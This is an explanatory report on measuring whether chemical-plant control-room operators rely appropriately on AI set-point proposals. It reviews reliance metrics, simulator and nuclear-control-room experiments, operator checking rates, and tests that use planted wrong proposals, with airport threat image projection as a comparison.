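People can also keep obeying warnings that carry no information. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* reports an experiment in which participants partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were but kept responding to the uninformative ones until the end. These warnings were hardest to ignore when the display combined them with the information participants were judging. A plant that draws the AI's target on the steam trend should therefore check whether operators still notice when the target is wrong.

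### What the operator thought first

An operator who accepts a proposal may have been about to make the same change anyway, whether the proposal is correct or wrong. Acceptance therefore doesn't show that the AI influenced the operator, but the four groups count it as following the AI.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, solve this by asking people for a judgement before they see the advice and then letting them revise it. With a first judgement, the advice and a final decision that can each be right or wrong, there are eight possible combinations. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four in which the first judgement and the advice agree, because these can't show which of the two the person relied on. The other four give two scores:

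relative AI reliance = times the person switched to correct advice ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the advice was correct

relative self-reliance = times the person kept a correct judgement ÷ times the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Suppose operators in a simulator judge 200 cases before seeing the AI's proposals, and disagree with the AI on 50. In 40 of these, the operators are wrong and the AI is right, and they switch to its answer in 30. Relative AI reliance is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. In the other 10, the operators are right and the AI is wrong, and they keep their own judgment in 4, so relative self-reliance is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.40.

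The AI helped these operators overall. In the 50 disagreements, they would have been right 10 times without it and were right 34 times with it. But accepting every proposal would have made them right 40 times. In Schemmer and colleagues' terms, people improve on the AI only if the errors they stop outnumber the correct proposals they reject. These operators stopped 4 errors and rejected 10 correct proposals. Plant managers might still prefer the operators' 34 right decisions to the AI's 40 if the 4 errors were dangerous and the 10 rejected proposals would only have saved some steam.

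Schemmer and colleagues tested their scores on 199 people who had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 0.30 and relative self-reliance 0.72. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose to 0.39, a result of borderline statistical significance, while relative self-reliance hardly changed. The highlighting seems to have helped people accept good advice but not reject bad advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) found no benefit from explanations among 274 participants. Explanations that included examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, even though they appeared to make the AI easier to interpret.

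People in such experiments often trust themselves too much. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

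Schemmer and colleagues point out that committing to a judgement first may anchor people to it, which could explain the low score for AI reliance. Control-room operators who see the AI's proposal straight away have no earlier judgement to anchor them, so the score doesn't show that they also rely on AI too little.

### Relying at the wrong rate or in the wrong cases

In the simulator example, operators gave up six of their ten correct judgements. Telling them to follow the AI less would probably make their performance worse. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows why by separating two sources of loss. People can follow the AI too often or too rarely, or they can follow it at a sensible rate but in the wrong cases.

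Their method compares people's results with what someone could achieve by choosing between the two judgements in different ways. For the 50 disagreements, counting one point per right decision:

| How to settle the disagreements | Right decisions out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Always keep the operators' judgement | 10 |
| Always follow the AI (the better single source) | 40 |
| Pick the right one every time (perfect choice) | 50 |
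| Follow the AI 36 times, in the best possible cases | 46 |
| What the operators actually did | 34 |

The operators followed the AI 36 times, 30 of them rightly and 6 wrongly. Someone who also followed it 36 times but chose the cases perfectly would get those 36 right, plus the 10 in which the operators' own judgement was correct. The two losses are:

reliance loss = (perfect choice − best result at the operators' rate) ÷ (perfect choice − better single source)

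discrimination loss = (best result at the operators' rate − actual result) ÷ (perfect choice − better single source)

The reliance loss is (50 − 46) ÷ 10, or 0.4, and the discrimination loss is (46 − 34) ÷ 10, or 1.2. Three-quarters of the loss therefore comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. The operators followed it slightly too rarely, in 72% of disagreements rather than the ideal 80%, so telling them to follow it less would move them further from the ideal.

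The perfect score of 50 assumes hindsight, because nobody could always tell from the screen who was right. The real losses would therefore be smaller. Guo and colleagues treat a figure like this as an upper bound. They get a lower bound by grouping similar cases and asking how well a perfect reasoner could do knowing only the group.

Guo and colleagues used their method to reanalyse an experiment in which people answered questions from a law school admission test, and they reached a different conclusion from the original researchers, who suspected that explanations had made people follow the AI too readily. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance far more. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people recognise where the AI is likely to fail, instead of adjusting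 their general trust in it. In the gas unit, the screen could show that the analyser's reading had not changed for three hours, rather than reminding operators that the AI is sometimes wrong.

The method works with any scale of gains and losses, so a plant could count a release of hydrogen sulphide as far worse than wasted steam. However, it assumes a choice between two options. If steam is flowing at 20.0 tonnes an hour, the AI proposes 19.2 and the operator sets 19.6, the operator has chosen neither the AI's value nor the existing one. Guo and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

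### Disagreement about the measures

Guo and colleagues would say that the operators in the example's 50 cases under-rely on the AI, because they followed it in 72% of disagreements instead of 80%. Someone using relative self-reliance would say that the same operators over-rely on it, because they gave up six of their ten correct judgements.

Raees and Papangelis (2026) found this kind of confusion throughout the field. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of 22 experiments, identified three competing views. Ten experiments used the traditional view, in which only the correctness of the advice and the final decision matters. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. Two used a "dominance" view, based on whether the technology pulled people towards better or worse decisions.

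The names of reliance measures can mislead because definitions differ. Switching from a wrong initial answer to correct advice is "appropriate reliance" in the traditional view and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view. If the person's initial answer, the AI's advice and the final decision are all wrong, the case is over-reliance in the traditional view, but Schemmer and colleagues exclude it. A vendor that reports low over-reliance should therefore have to supply the formula and the counts behind it.

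The experiments also differ greatly from control-room work. Raees and Papangelis note that 20 of the 22 used novices, and that most measures assume a fixed right answer. Experiments usually treat each decision as a one-off, so they provide little evidence of how reliance changes over months of using the same system.

### Stated trust and actual behaviour

Asking operators how much they trust the AI is easier than any of these calculations, but it is a poor substitute. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI tended to follow its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so self-reported reliance accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often people followed the recommendations.

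Lee gives reasons for the gap between trust and reliance. People may distrust a system but follow it anyway because they are short of time or their organisation expects them to. Others trust it in general but ignore it in critical cases. A night crew with several alarms active could easily follow a system it distrusts.

Even an accurate measure of trust wouldn't show whether more trust was good or bad. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the AI more were better at accepting correct advice and worse at resisting wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis likewise conclude that trust and confidence ratings don't necessarily reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately.

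A trust survey can still help explain behaviour. If crew B says it distrusts the AI but accepts 75% of the AI's errors, a manager should ask about workload or whether operators feel allowed to object.

### Why live control is harder to score

In an experiment, researchers know the right answer and can ask for a judgement before showing the advice. At a plant, nobody records what the operator would have done without the proposal to cut steam. If someone reviews the proposals, ordinary logs are enough to calculate the scores of crews A and B, but not relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance or Guo and colleagues' two losses.

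The right action may also never become clear, because several settings may be equally good. If anything from 19.0 to 19.6 tonnes an hour would have worked, calling 19.2 right and 19.5 wrong makes little sense. A plant can instead define a wrong proposal by its consequences, for example as one that would have taken the gas outside its limit or wasted more than a stated amount of steam.

Those consequences are hard to observe because operators change them. The better operators supervise, the less the AI's errors show up in the process data. If the operator rejects the cut and the gas stays within its limit, the trend looks normal, and a reviewer may conclude that the override was unnecessary, although it may be the reason the gas stayed clean. If the operator accepts the cut but restores the steam at 03:40, the gas also stays clean, and the wrong proposal looks harmless.

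A single fault can also lead to repeated rejections. If the analyser stays stuck, the AI may propose the same cut every 15 minutes, and an operator who rejects it eight times appears to have caught eight errors. The plant should count these rejections as one case, because otherwise one fault could determine a crew's score for the month.

### Expert review

The most direct remedy is a two-step engineering review. First, the engineers see only what was available to the operator at the time and judge what a competent person would have done. Then they see the later data and decide whether the proposal was wrong. An operator who accepts a wrong proposal from a 98% accurate AI, with no sign of trouble on the screen, hasn't been careless. The case should still count as a wrong action reaching the plant, but retraining the operator would be pointless.

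Nobody will review all 1,000 proposals every month, so engineers have to estimate the missed errors from a sample. Suppose they check every override and a random 200 of the 980 accepted proposals. For crew B, they should find about 3 wrong proposals in the sample, which scales up to roughly 15 missed errors and a catch rate of 5 out of 20, or 25%. For crew A, only 2 of the 980 accepted proposals are wrong. The sample has a 63% chance of containing neither, which would make the estimated catch rate 100%. If it contains one, the estimate is 79%. A review of this size can usually distinguish a good crew from a bad one, but gives only a rough estimate of a good crew's catch rate.

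The engineers can find more errors by reviewing every accepted proposal that a later laboratory result contradicts and a sample of the rest. They then have to estimate the number of errors in each group separately, because errors are more common in the first.

Reviewers' mistakes can greatly distort a crew's measured catch rate. If engineers review everything crew A accepted and wrongly mark just 2% of the correct proposals as errors, they add about 20 false errors to the 2 real ones the crew missed, and the crew's catch rate appears to be 45% instead of 90%. Before counting a proposal as a missed error, the plant should have a second engineer judge it without seeing the first one's verdict. Even then, two engineers who trust the same faulty analyser will make the same mistake.

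### Simulator replay

A simulator can show what would have happened if the operator had accepted a rejected proposal. Engineers load the state of the plant at 03:12 and run it forward twice, once with steam at the operator's 20.0 tonnes an hour and once at the proposed 19.2. If the gas goes bad only in the second run, the override was right.

Engineers need to start the replay from the laboratory result. If they start it from the stuck analyser's reading, which the AI also used, the simulated gas will be too clean and the AI's proposal will look correct. A similar problem arises if the AI was trained on the same simulator, because any gap between the simulator and the real process would then affect both the AI and its test.

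Engineers can check the simulator by replaying accepted proposals, because the plant has recorded what followed. If the simulator can't reproduce those outcomes, engineers shouldn't use it to judge rejected proposals. Replay also requires an assumption about what the operator would have done next. Simulating the bad branch with no further operator action gives the worst case. This helps in judging how serious an error was, but it overstates the harm that an alert operator would have allowed.

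### Judging first, now and then

To find out what operators think before they see the AI's advice, a plant could pick a random 5% of proposals and show the AI's steam set point only after the operator has entered one. This would give the plant the data for Schemmer and colleagues' scores and Guo and colleagues' losses, and give operators some of the practice that Bainbridge thought automation takes away.

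The main difficulty is the small number of useful cases. In the gas-treatment unit, a 5% sample is 50 proposals a month, and the AI gets an average of one of them wrong. If operators are right at first in half of those, collecting the ten cases in the earlier example would take 20 months. Cases in which the operator is wrong and the AI is right build up faster, and at five a month the plant would have 40 in eight months. So judge-first sampling can show fairly soon whether operators reject good advice, but planted errors are needed to measure within a reasonable time whether they resist bad advice.

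Judging first also changes the behaviour the plant wants to measure. Schemmer and colleagues cite evidence that it can reduce over-reliance, so operators will probably look more careful in the sampled cases than in the other 95%. Guo and colleagues found a more mixed effect when they reanalysed an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again. Judging first brought people closer to the right rate of reliance but made them slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI. The method also takes time, so it doesn't suit an AI that acts every 30 seconds, and a plant should not hide proposals during an upset.

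Berger and colleagues propose that, by default, a person and the AI decide separately and a second person settles any disagreement. In their analysis, this beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It needed the second person in 22 to 49% of cases, which would mean hundreds of proposals a month in the gas unit. It was also worse at stopping the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong and the first person had disagreed with it, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who saw the advice themselves. The method still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. A plant where preventing the rare dangerous error matters most could therefore get better decisions on average but less protection against that error.

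When operators can't record a judgement before seeing the AI's advice, Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating it with a model built from cases that people solved without AI. Plants are unusually well placed to do this because their archives may hold years of set points that operators chose before the AI arrived. Engineers could find past situations like the one at 03:12 and see what operators did with the steam. But those operators adjusted the steam themselves every day, and the people now watching the AI may no longer make the same choices.

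## What control-room experiments have measured

Simulator experiments avoid much of the difficulty of scoring how operators control a live plant. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared people who ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with an AI's advice and people who ran it without. The results suggest that AI advice can make people faster but less aware of what the process is doing. However, the study has serious weaknesses, and the AI's advice was never wrong.

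### The formaldehyde plant

Graduate students in chemical engineering ran a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. All had screens showing the process, a list of alarms and a written procedure for each alarm. The AI group also had a suggestion box that named the cause of a developing fault, even before an alarm, and listed the steps to take.

Two models produced these suggestions. A probabilistic model built from expert knowledge identified the fault and gave a range for the correction. A reinforcement-learning model then calculated an exact setting, which appeared only if it fell within that range. Participants acknowledged a suggestion by pressing a button and then made the change themselves.

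Each participant dealt with three faults, for 15 to 18 minutes each:

- The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails, and the operator has to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply fails. The operator switches to a backup that starts slowly, and meanwhile turns down a pump to slow the fall in pressure.
- A temperature control fails, and adjusting the cooling water by hand doesn't help. While a field operator fixes the problem, the control-room operator has to keep the reactor from overheating as more alarms come in.

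The researchers logged alarms, participants' control actions, and the displays and procedures they opened. Participants wore glasses that tracked their eyes and a smartwatch that measured pulse, temperature and sweating. Questionnaires covered workload, awareness and trust.

The study measures three times, which correspond to different steps in the earlier steam example, where the AI cut the steam too far at 14:00:

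| Measure | Definition in the study | Matching step in the steam example |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Time of the first control action | Steam raised, 14:12 |
| Response time | Time of the last control action in the expected area | AI suspended, 14:14 |
| Recovery time | Time to recover the critical alarm | Process recovers, 14:25 |

Reaction time differs slightly from intervention latency because the first action may not help. If an operator moved the wrong valve at 14:09, that would count as a reaction, but the first effective action would still be at 14:12. It is also unclear from the definitions when timing starts. If it started at the alarm for everyone, the AI group would have had a head start, because its members could get a warning before the alarm.

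### Faster, but perhaps less aware

The AI group reacted and recovered sooner, had fewer alarms, opened fewer process displays and kept closer to the settings in the procedure manual. Its members also found the work less demanding. But the consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. Abbas and colleagues present these results as averages rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so readers can see which group did better but not by how many minutes or alarms.

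The AI group scored lower on both measures of situation awareness. For SART, participants rate their own grasp of the situation and the demands on their attention. For SPAM, they answer questions during the scenario about what is happening, what they plan to do and what they expect to happen next. According to the paper's abstract and conclusion, the AI increased awareness, but the results and discussion sections report the opposite. The abstract is probably wrong, because the detailed results all show lower awareness with the AI.

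Even the lower scores are doubtful. SART is normally calculated like this:

awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

The formula in the paper is just demand minus supply. If the researchers calculated scores that way, a group that found the task less demanding would score lower even if it understood the plant equally well. The formula may only be a misprint. SPAM doesn't depend on that formula, but participants with more alarms tended to have higher SPAM scores, and the AI group had fewer alarms.

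The overall performance score is higher with AI in the journal article but lower with AI in the preprint by Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. Both versions base the score on how quickly participants recovered from the critical alarm, and the AI group recovered faster in both, so only the journal's result fits the definition. The score also adds little to the recovery time itself, because it is that time sorted into three grades.

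Combined results for the three faults hide a difference between them. During the third fault, when alarms piled up, the AI group became less accurate and found the work harder. The AI's recommended reactor settings changed constantly and abruptly, and participants had trouble following them. Advice that operators can't carry out fast enough may add to their workload when they have the least time.

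### Could the differences be due to chance?

Abbas and colleagues mention t-tests, which check whether two groups' averages differ by more than chance would explain, but they give no p-value for any difference between their two groups. Because they tested many measures, they lowered the significance threshold from the usual 0.05 to 0.0019. The results they report as significant are correlations, such as the one between slow reactions and low trust in the AI.

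The study was also too small to detect moderate differences at that threshold. With about 24 people in each group, two averages would have to differ by almost a full standard deviation to reach it, and a real difference half that size would nearly always go undetected. The paper also reports 47 participants in total but groups of 23 and 25, which add up to 48.

The findings are better treated as hypotheses, with some support from other research. Abbas and colleagues cite an experiment by Hsieh and colleagues (2012) in which 32 graduate students had to identify the right procedures for abnormal events at a nuclear plant. A decision support system cut their errors and their decision time by 25% each.

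### Advice that was always right

Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggestions as optimal, so their study could not measure over-reliance, because participants never had a wrong suggestion to reject. One of the study's measures also counts any departure from the AI's setting as an error, which makes following the AI part of the definition of good work. In a real plant, an operator might depart from the AI's setting to correct a mistake.

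Checking the AI's advice also seems wasteful when the advice is always correct, as it was in all three scenarios. The researchers compared one participant who checked the AI's suggestions against the written procedures with another who concentrated on the AI's advice. The one who checked took longer to recover, had more alarms and ended with worse consequences. Two people are too few to prove much, but the experiment was bound to favour whoever trusted the AI, because checking took time and could never reveal an error. If the AI had been wrong in one of the scenarios, the comparison might have gone the other way.

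Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*, describe how people behaved in what appears to be the wider experiment, with 92 participants in four groups, only one of which had the AI. Several people in that group didn't notice the AI's suggestions at first. Many preferred the written procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to follow a procedure properly. Participants tended to stop using the AI when it seemed to conflict with the procedure.

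These observations show how easily analysts can misread a log. Participants often forgot to press the button that acknowledged a suggestion, so counting button presses would understate how often they followed the AI. It is safer to count a suggestion as followed when the operator makes the recommended change. Another participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. In a plant's log, that slip could look like a deliberate and drastic override.

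### Wrong advice in a reactor simulator

In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues report two experiments for the NRC in which an automated system's advice was sometimes wrong. Students who had never operated a nuclear plant followed an emergency procedure for a loss of power, while researchers played the other two members of the crew. At each step the automation gave its own assessment, for example that a valve was shut. The researchers scripted its errors and told participants that the automation was highly reliable but not perfect.

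The first experiment, with 45 students, compared two arrangements close to advice and veto. Participants reacted faster under veto, averaging 7.3 seconds compared with 8.8 under advice, but felt more time pressure and rated their workload higher. Watkins and colleagues suggest that keeping track of the time left to object added to the workload. Two of the 25 assessments in each session were wrong, but the experiment measured performance only by reaction time, so it can't show whether participants accepted more wrong assessments under veto.

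The second experiment did measure accuracy. Its 31 student participants approved or rejected each assessment, and the advice was wrong in six of the 45 steps in each session. In some steps they checked the state of an instrument or control, and in others they judged whether the automation's proposed rate of change in the plant's power was within a safe limit.

Watkins and colleagues define dependence on the automation as the percentage of steps in which participants followed its recommendation. For these two kinds of step, their formula actually calculates accuracy, because it adds the correct recommendations that participants accepted to the wrong ones they rejected. The figures in their accuracy and dependence tables are identical. The reported 94% dependence on automation in checking steps means that participants were right 94% of the time.

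They don't report an average catch rate, but the accuracy figures set a minimum. In the checking steps, participants were right in 94.4% of 17 cases, so they made an average of 0.95 mistakes each. If every mistake was a failure to reject one of the two wrong assessments, they still caught 1.05 of the 2, or 53%. If all their mistakes were rejections of correct advice, they caught both. The same calculation works for the power changes:

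| | Checking | Power changes |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, of which wrong advice | 17, of which 2 | 20, of which 2 |
| Accuracy of someone who accepts everything | 88% | 90% |
| Participants' average accuracy | 94.4% | 97.3% |
| Catch rate, lowest possible | 53% | 73% |
| Catch rate, highest possible | 100% | 100% |

Participants did better than they would have by accepting everything, but with an accuracy of 94% they could still have missed almost half of the automation's errors. The power changes were also an easy test, because participants only had to see whether a number was above 50. The gas-treatment unit's screen would not show so plainly that the stuck analyser's reading was wrong.

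In a third kind of step, participants watched a gauge for up to five minutes and reported when it crossed a threshold. They succeeded in about 83% of cases, their lowest accuracy on any of the main tasks. Their dependence on automation was also lowest here, at 47%, and Watkins and colleagues suggest that relying on it too little may have hurt their performance. The timing of the automation's assessment is a simpler explanation for at least part of the low figure. The assessment came only after the five minutes were over, so vigilant participants who spotted the change earlier would report it by hand. The formula didn't count that as dependence, which would make them appear to distrust the automation.

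People who had said beforehand that they expected automation to perform almost perfectly tended to over-rely on it, rejecting fewer of the wrong power changes, at least when the screen highlighted the exact instrument they needed (correlation −0.47). However, the same table reports 180 correlations between attitudes and performance, and about nine of them would look significant by chance. Trust ratings given after the session had no significant relationship with dependence on the automation.

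### Low workload and missed gauges

Throughout both experiments, participants also had to watch twelve other gauges, without help from the automation, and tap any that fell below 20%. In the second experiment they noticed only 58% of the drops, although they rated their overall workload at about 17 out of 100 on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire.

An operator can therefore handle the AI's proposals well, find the work easy and still miss much of what the AI doesn't flag. A plant that scored only the answers to proposals would have rated these students at over 90%. Students who did well on the main task also tended to do well at monitoring the gauges, so they weren't neglecting one to do better on the other. Watkins and colleagues see a possible risk of underload over longer shifts, in which people have so little to do that their attention drifts.

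A low workload score after AI is introduced could mean that operators have spare attention or that they have stopped paying attention. Asking operators to rate their workload from 1 to 5 after an event takes only seconds and can help explain a slow response, but it doesn't measure how well they are supervising.

Body sensors gave conflicting results. In the second experiment, brain-wave recordings showed less activity while participants watched for a gauge to change, but a forehead sensor showed more oxygen in the brain than during other tasks. Watkins and colleagues plausibly interpret this as a sign that the task is demanding but also makes people less alert. A manager with only one of the sensors would see only one of those effects. Some data were also missing, so the heart-rate analysis covers only 19 of the 31 participants. The formaldehyde study had a similar conflict, with more sweating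 but a slower pulse in the AI group.

Measuring operators' situation awareness cannot replace measuring whether they catch faults. Watkins and colleagues cite a nuclear control-room experiment by Skraaning, Eitrheim and Lau (2010). The researchers made it easier to see what the automation was doing. Operators' awareness and trust improved, but they became worse at detecting disturbances, possibly because they had too much to watch.

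### Students, former operators and licensed crews

The formaldehyde study and the reactor experiments used students, who are easier to recruit than operators and start with knowledge similar to one another's. The NRC has tested whether students' results carry over to people who have run a reactor. Its researchers simplified the panels for students, with 43% fewer controls, and later ran a similar study with formerly licensed operators on a full-scale simulator. Workload followed broadly similar patterns in the two groups, with some differences in detail.

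This comparison supports using students to study workload in tasks that follow a written procedure, but it doesn't show that students and operators catch the same errors. Checking whether a valve is open takes little knowledge of reactors, but rejecting the steam cut at 03:12 required knowing what a laboratory result of 3.8 implied about the analyser. Watkins and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether their findings on trust apply to experienced operators.

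Experience could change the results in either direction. Experienced operators know the process better, so they should recognise more wrong proposals. But Watkins and colleagues cite a review that found experienced operators tend to trust and rely on well-designed automation more. In another study they cite, experienced operators preferred to reset alarms by hand even though the automatic reset was faster and easier.

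The formaldehyde data are just as mixed. Among the six participants the researchers examined individually, those who knew the industry better tended to prefer the written procedures. Across the whole study, however, participants more familiar with control rooms used the AI's suggestions more.

The frequency of faults differs even more from real work. In the second reactor experiment, each session contained six pieces of wrong advice, while a crew in the gas-treatment unit gets an average of five a month. People who have just seen the automation make a mistake are probably more alert for the next one. The experiments also lasted a few hours at most, so they can't show how vigilant operators are at the end of a night shift.

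A plant should therefore use the methods of these experiments but not rely on their percentages. It can run its own crews through the same scenarios on its training simulator, with and without the AI, and repeat the sessions months later. Having each crew work under both conditions, in varying order, would avoid a problem in the formaldehyde study, where any difference between the groups could have come from the people in them. The scenarios should include problems that the AI doesn't flag, because participants in the reactor study did worst on the gauges that the automation didn't cover.

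### What operators check

Overrides and delays show what operators did, and logs of the displays and procedures they opened can show what they looked at before they acted. Operators check correct proposals as well as wrong ones, so the plant can use these logs to gather evidence from every proposal instead of waiting for an error.

Suppose a crew in the gas-treatment unit answers 250 proposals a month. In January it opens the laboratory results before answering 150 of them (60%), but by April it does so for 75 (30%). If none of April's five wrong proposals comes from a faulty analyser, the override rate and the catch rate may not change, and the crew will probably answer faster. The drop in checking still shows that the crew has become less likely to notice the next stuck analyser.

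None of these experiments tested whether operators' checking declines before errors get through, though that is a reasonable expectation. Testing it would take months of data from the same operators, with enough wrong proposals to also measure how often they catch them.

The number of displays opened is hard to interpret on its own. In the formaldehyde study, the AI group opened fewer displays, and Abbas and colleagues see this as a benefit because the AI had made the problem simpler. They may be right, since the AI's advice was always correct, but people who had stopped checking would also open fewer displays. Opening more displays isn't always better either. Amazu and colleagues found that participants whose alarms weren't sorted by priority opened more displays than necessary because they didn't know which alarm was critical.

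A better measure is how often operators look at something that could prove the AI wrong:

checking rate = proposals for which the operator consulted independent evidence before answering ÷ all proposals answered

For the steam proposals, the laboratory result counts as independent evidence, but the analyser's own trend doesn't. Engineers would have to make a short list of independent sources for each type of proposal. The right checking rate is probably below 100%, since few operators need a laboratory result to approve a tiny change in steam. The plant should compare each crew with its own past and look at high-stakes proposals separately.

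Logs also don't show whether operators looked at evidence that is always on the screen, because nobody has to open it. Eye tracking can show this. In the formaldehyde study, some members of the AI group looked only at the AI's suggested steps, some also looked at its exact setting, some looked only at the written procedures, and some compared the AI with the procedures. Participants who thought it important to verify the AI's suggestions also opened more process displays and looked at things for longer. However, the study's heat maps add up gaze over a whole period, and a plant would need the time of each glance to tell whether someone looked at the evidence before or after accepting a suggestion.

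Most of this equipment belongs in a simulator:

| Measure | Where the data come from | Practical during real shifts? |
|---|---|---|
| Displays and procedures opened | Control system logs | Yes, if the logs record times and the workstation |
| Laboratory results consulted, calls to field operators | Laboratory system, shift log | Yes, though calls are easy to miss |
| Workload rating | One question after an event | Yes, occasionally |
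| Questions about situation awareness | A researcher or trainer | Only in a simulator, since they interrupt the work |
| Gaze | Glasses or cameras | Better in a simulator |
| Pulse, sweating, brain activity | Sensors on the body | No, mostly a research tool, with legal limits as well |

A plant could use an eye tracker in a few simulator sessions to see which displays operators check before a good override, then track the use of those displays in its ordinary logs.

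### Predicting operator failure in real time

Abbas and colleagues also tried to predict which participants would fail while they were still working. They used a hidden Markov model, which treats the data as coming from a system that moves between states nobody observes directly. The model estimated the current state every second from process measurements, alarms and participants' actions, such as how often they had opened procedures. One of its three states appeared in participants who went on to fail but never in those who avoided a serious failure. The researchers report an accuracy of 95.8% for the third scenario.

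That figure is probably too optimistic. The researchers describe how they tuned the model but don't mention testing it on separate participants. A model that fits a few dozen people very well can do much worse on others.

It is also unclear whether the model predicts human error. Its inputs include process measurements, and the definition of failure includes an overheated reactor, so it could have learned that a reactor that is getting hot tends to overheat, whatever the operator does. The researchers could test this by comparing the model with an ordinary temperature alarm, or with a version that has no data on the participants' actions. They say they have not yet explored how predicted failure relates to workload and awareness.

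Even if the accuracy held up, many warnings would be wrong, because failures are rare. Suppose operators fail to respond in time to 6% of anomalies, as in the earlier example, and the model correctly predicts 95.8% of both failures and successes. Out of 1,000 anomalies, it would correctly warn of about 57 of the 60 failures and wrongly warn about 39 of the 940 that operators would have handled. Four in ten warnings would be false, rising to eight in ten if operators failed in only 1% of anomalies.

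Whether false warnings matter depends on what the plant does with them. Abbas and colleagues suggest using the predictions in training, showing them to the operator or a supervisor, or offering to let the AI take over if the operator agrees. A false warning does little harm if a colleague comes over to look at the screen, but if the AI offers to take over, it interrupts an operator who was about to solve the problem. The offer is also risky when the warning is right, because the AI may have caused the anomaly.

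## Testing operators with planted errors

Each crew in the gas-treatment unit gets an average of five wrong AI proposals a month. If reviewers find all five and the crew caught four, its measured catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to over 99%. The plant can get more cases to count by using planted errors, which are known wrong recommendations or simulated faults that someone inserts to test whether operators notice them. The plant decides how many to insert, and nobody has to work out afterwards whether they were wrong.

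The idea is older than AI and was first meant for work much like industrial control. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales quote Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

### How many tests a plant needs

As with the 20 faultless drills mentioned earlier, a clean record proves less than it seems to. If a crew's true miss rate is p, its chance of getting through n tests without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a clean record still allows, at 95% confidence:

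highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A crew that misses nothing in 30 tests could still be missing about one error in ten. HSE's most favourable planning figure for an operator is one failure in a hundred, and a plant would need about 300 tests without a miss to support it.

Telling a good crew from a mediocre one also takes dozens of tests. Suppose a plant wants to distinguish a catch rate of 90% from one of 75%. It accepts a 5% chance of wrongly faulting the better crew and wants an 80% chance of detecting the worse one. The usual approximation is:

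n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) ÷ (0.90 − 0.75)]²

This gives 33 tests, and the plant would conclude that a crew catches less than 90% of errors if it missed seven or more. Because misses come in whole numbers, the exact chance of detecting the worse crew is closer to 75%. Without planted errors, a crew that meets five natural errors a month would need between six and seven months to reach 33, and reviewers would have to find every one of those errors.

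### A test from start to finish

Suppose engineers want to know whether operators would reject a proposal to cut steam when the treated gas is already close to its hydrogen sulphide limit. They wait until a real laboratory result is close to the limit, then plant a proposal to cut the steam from 20.0 to 19.2 tonnes an hour. Every measurement, trend and alarm on the screen stays real, so an operator who checks will find the evidence against the proposal, and everyone can still monitor the actual process.

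An accidental cut would do the most harm at that moment, so the engineers first set a safe limit. They use a simulator to confirm that if the cut reached the valve, operators would have at least 30 minutes to reverse it. If no cut is both safe enough and clearly wrong, they test that error in the simulator instead. They run no tests during upsets or shift handovers, and an engineer outside the control room can stop the test at any time.

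The planted proposal appears in the usual place and format, and the software holds back the AI's genuine proposals until the test is over. The software records when the planted proposal appeared, what the operator opened and how the operator answered. Latency here is the time between the proposal appearing and the operator answering.

The software then cancels the proposal before it can reach the process. If the control system takes the new value from the AI's screen, the software can simply block it. If operators type accepted values into the control system by hand, a message has to appear as soon as they press "accept". Operators who reject the proposal need the message just as quickly, because they may be about to suspend the AI or send a technician to check the analyser. The screen then shows the AI's genuine proposal, if there is one. The log marks the planted proposal as a test, so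 that nobody counts it as an AI error or retrains the AI on it.

In the debrief, someone asks the operator what they saw and why they answered as they did. If the operator missed the error because the laboratory result was on another screen, the test has found a fault in the display.

This procedure suits the advice and veto modes, where the AI makes proposals that testers can fake. Under autonomous control the AI makes no proposals, and a live test would require it to take a wrong action for real, so those tests belong in a simulator.

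### Fake weapons in airport baggage

Airports have used planted errors on a large scale for years. Their system, threat image projection, inserts a fake bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, typically in 1 to 4% of bags. When a screener sees something suspicious and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether it inserted the item. If it did, it removes the item and the screener has to examine the bag again, since the bag could also contain a real weapon. Hofer and Schwaninger report in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a message also appears when a screener misses a fake item. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate (the share of fake items they detect) falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

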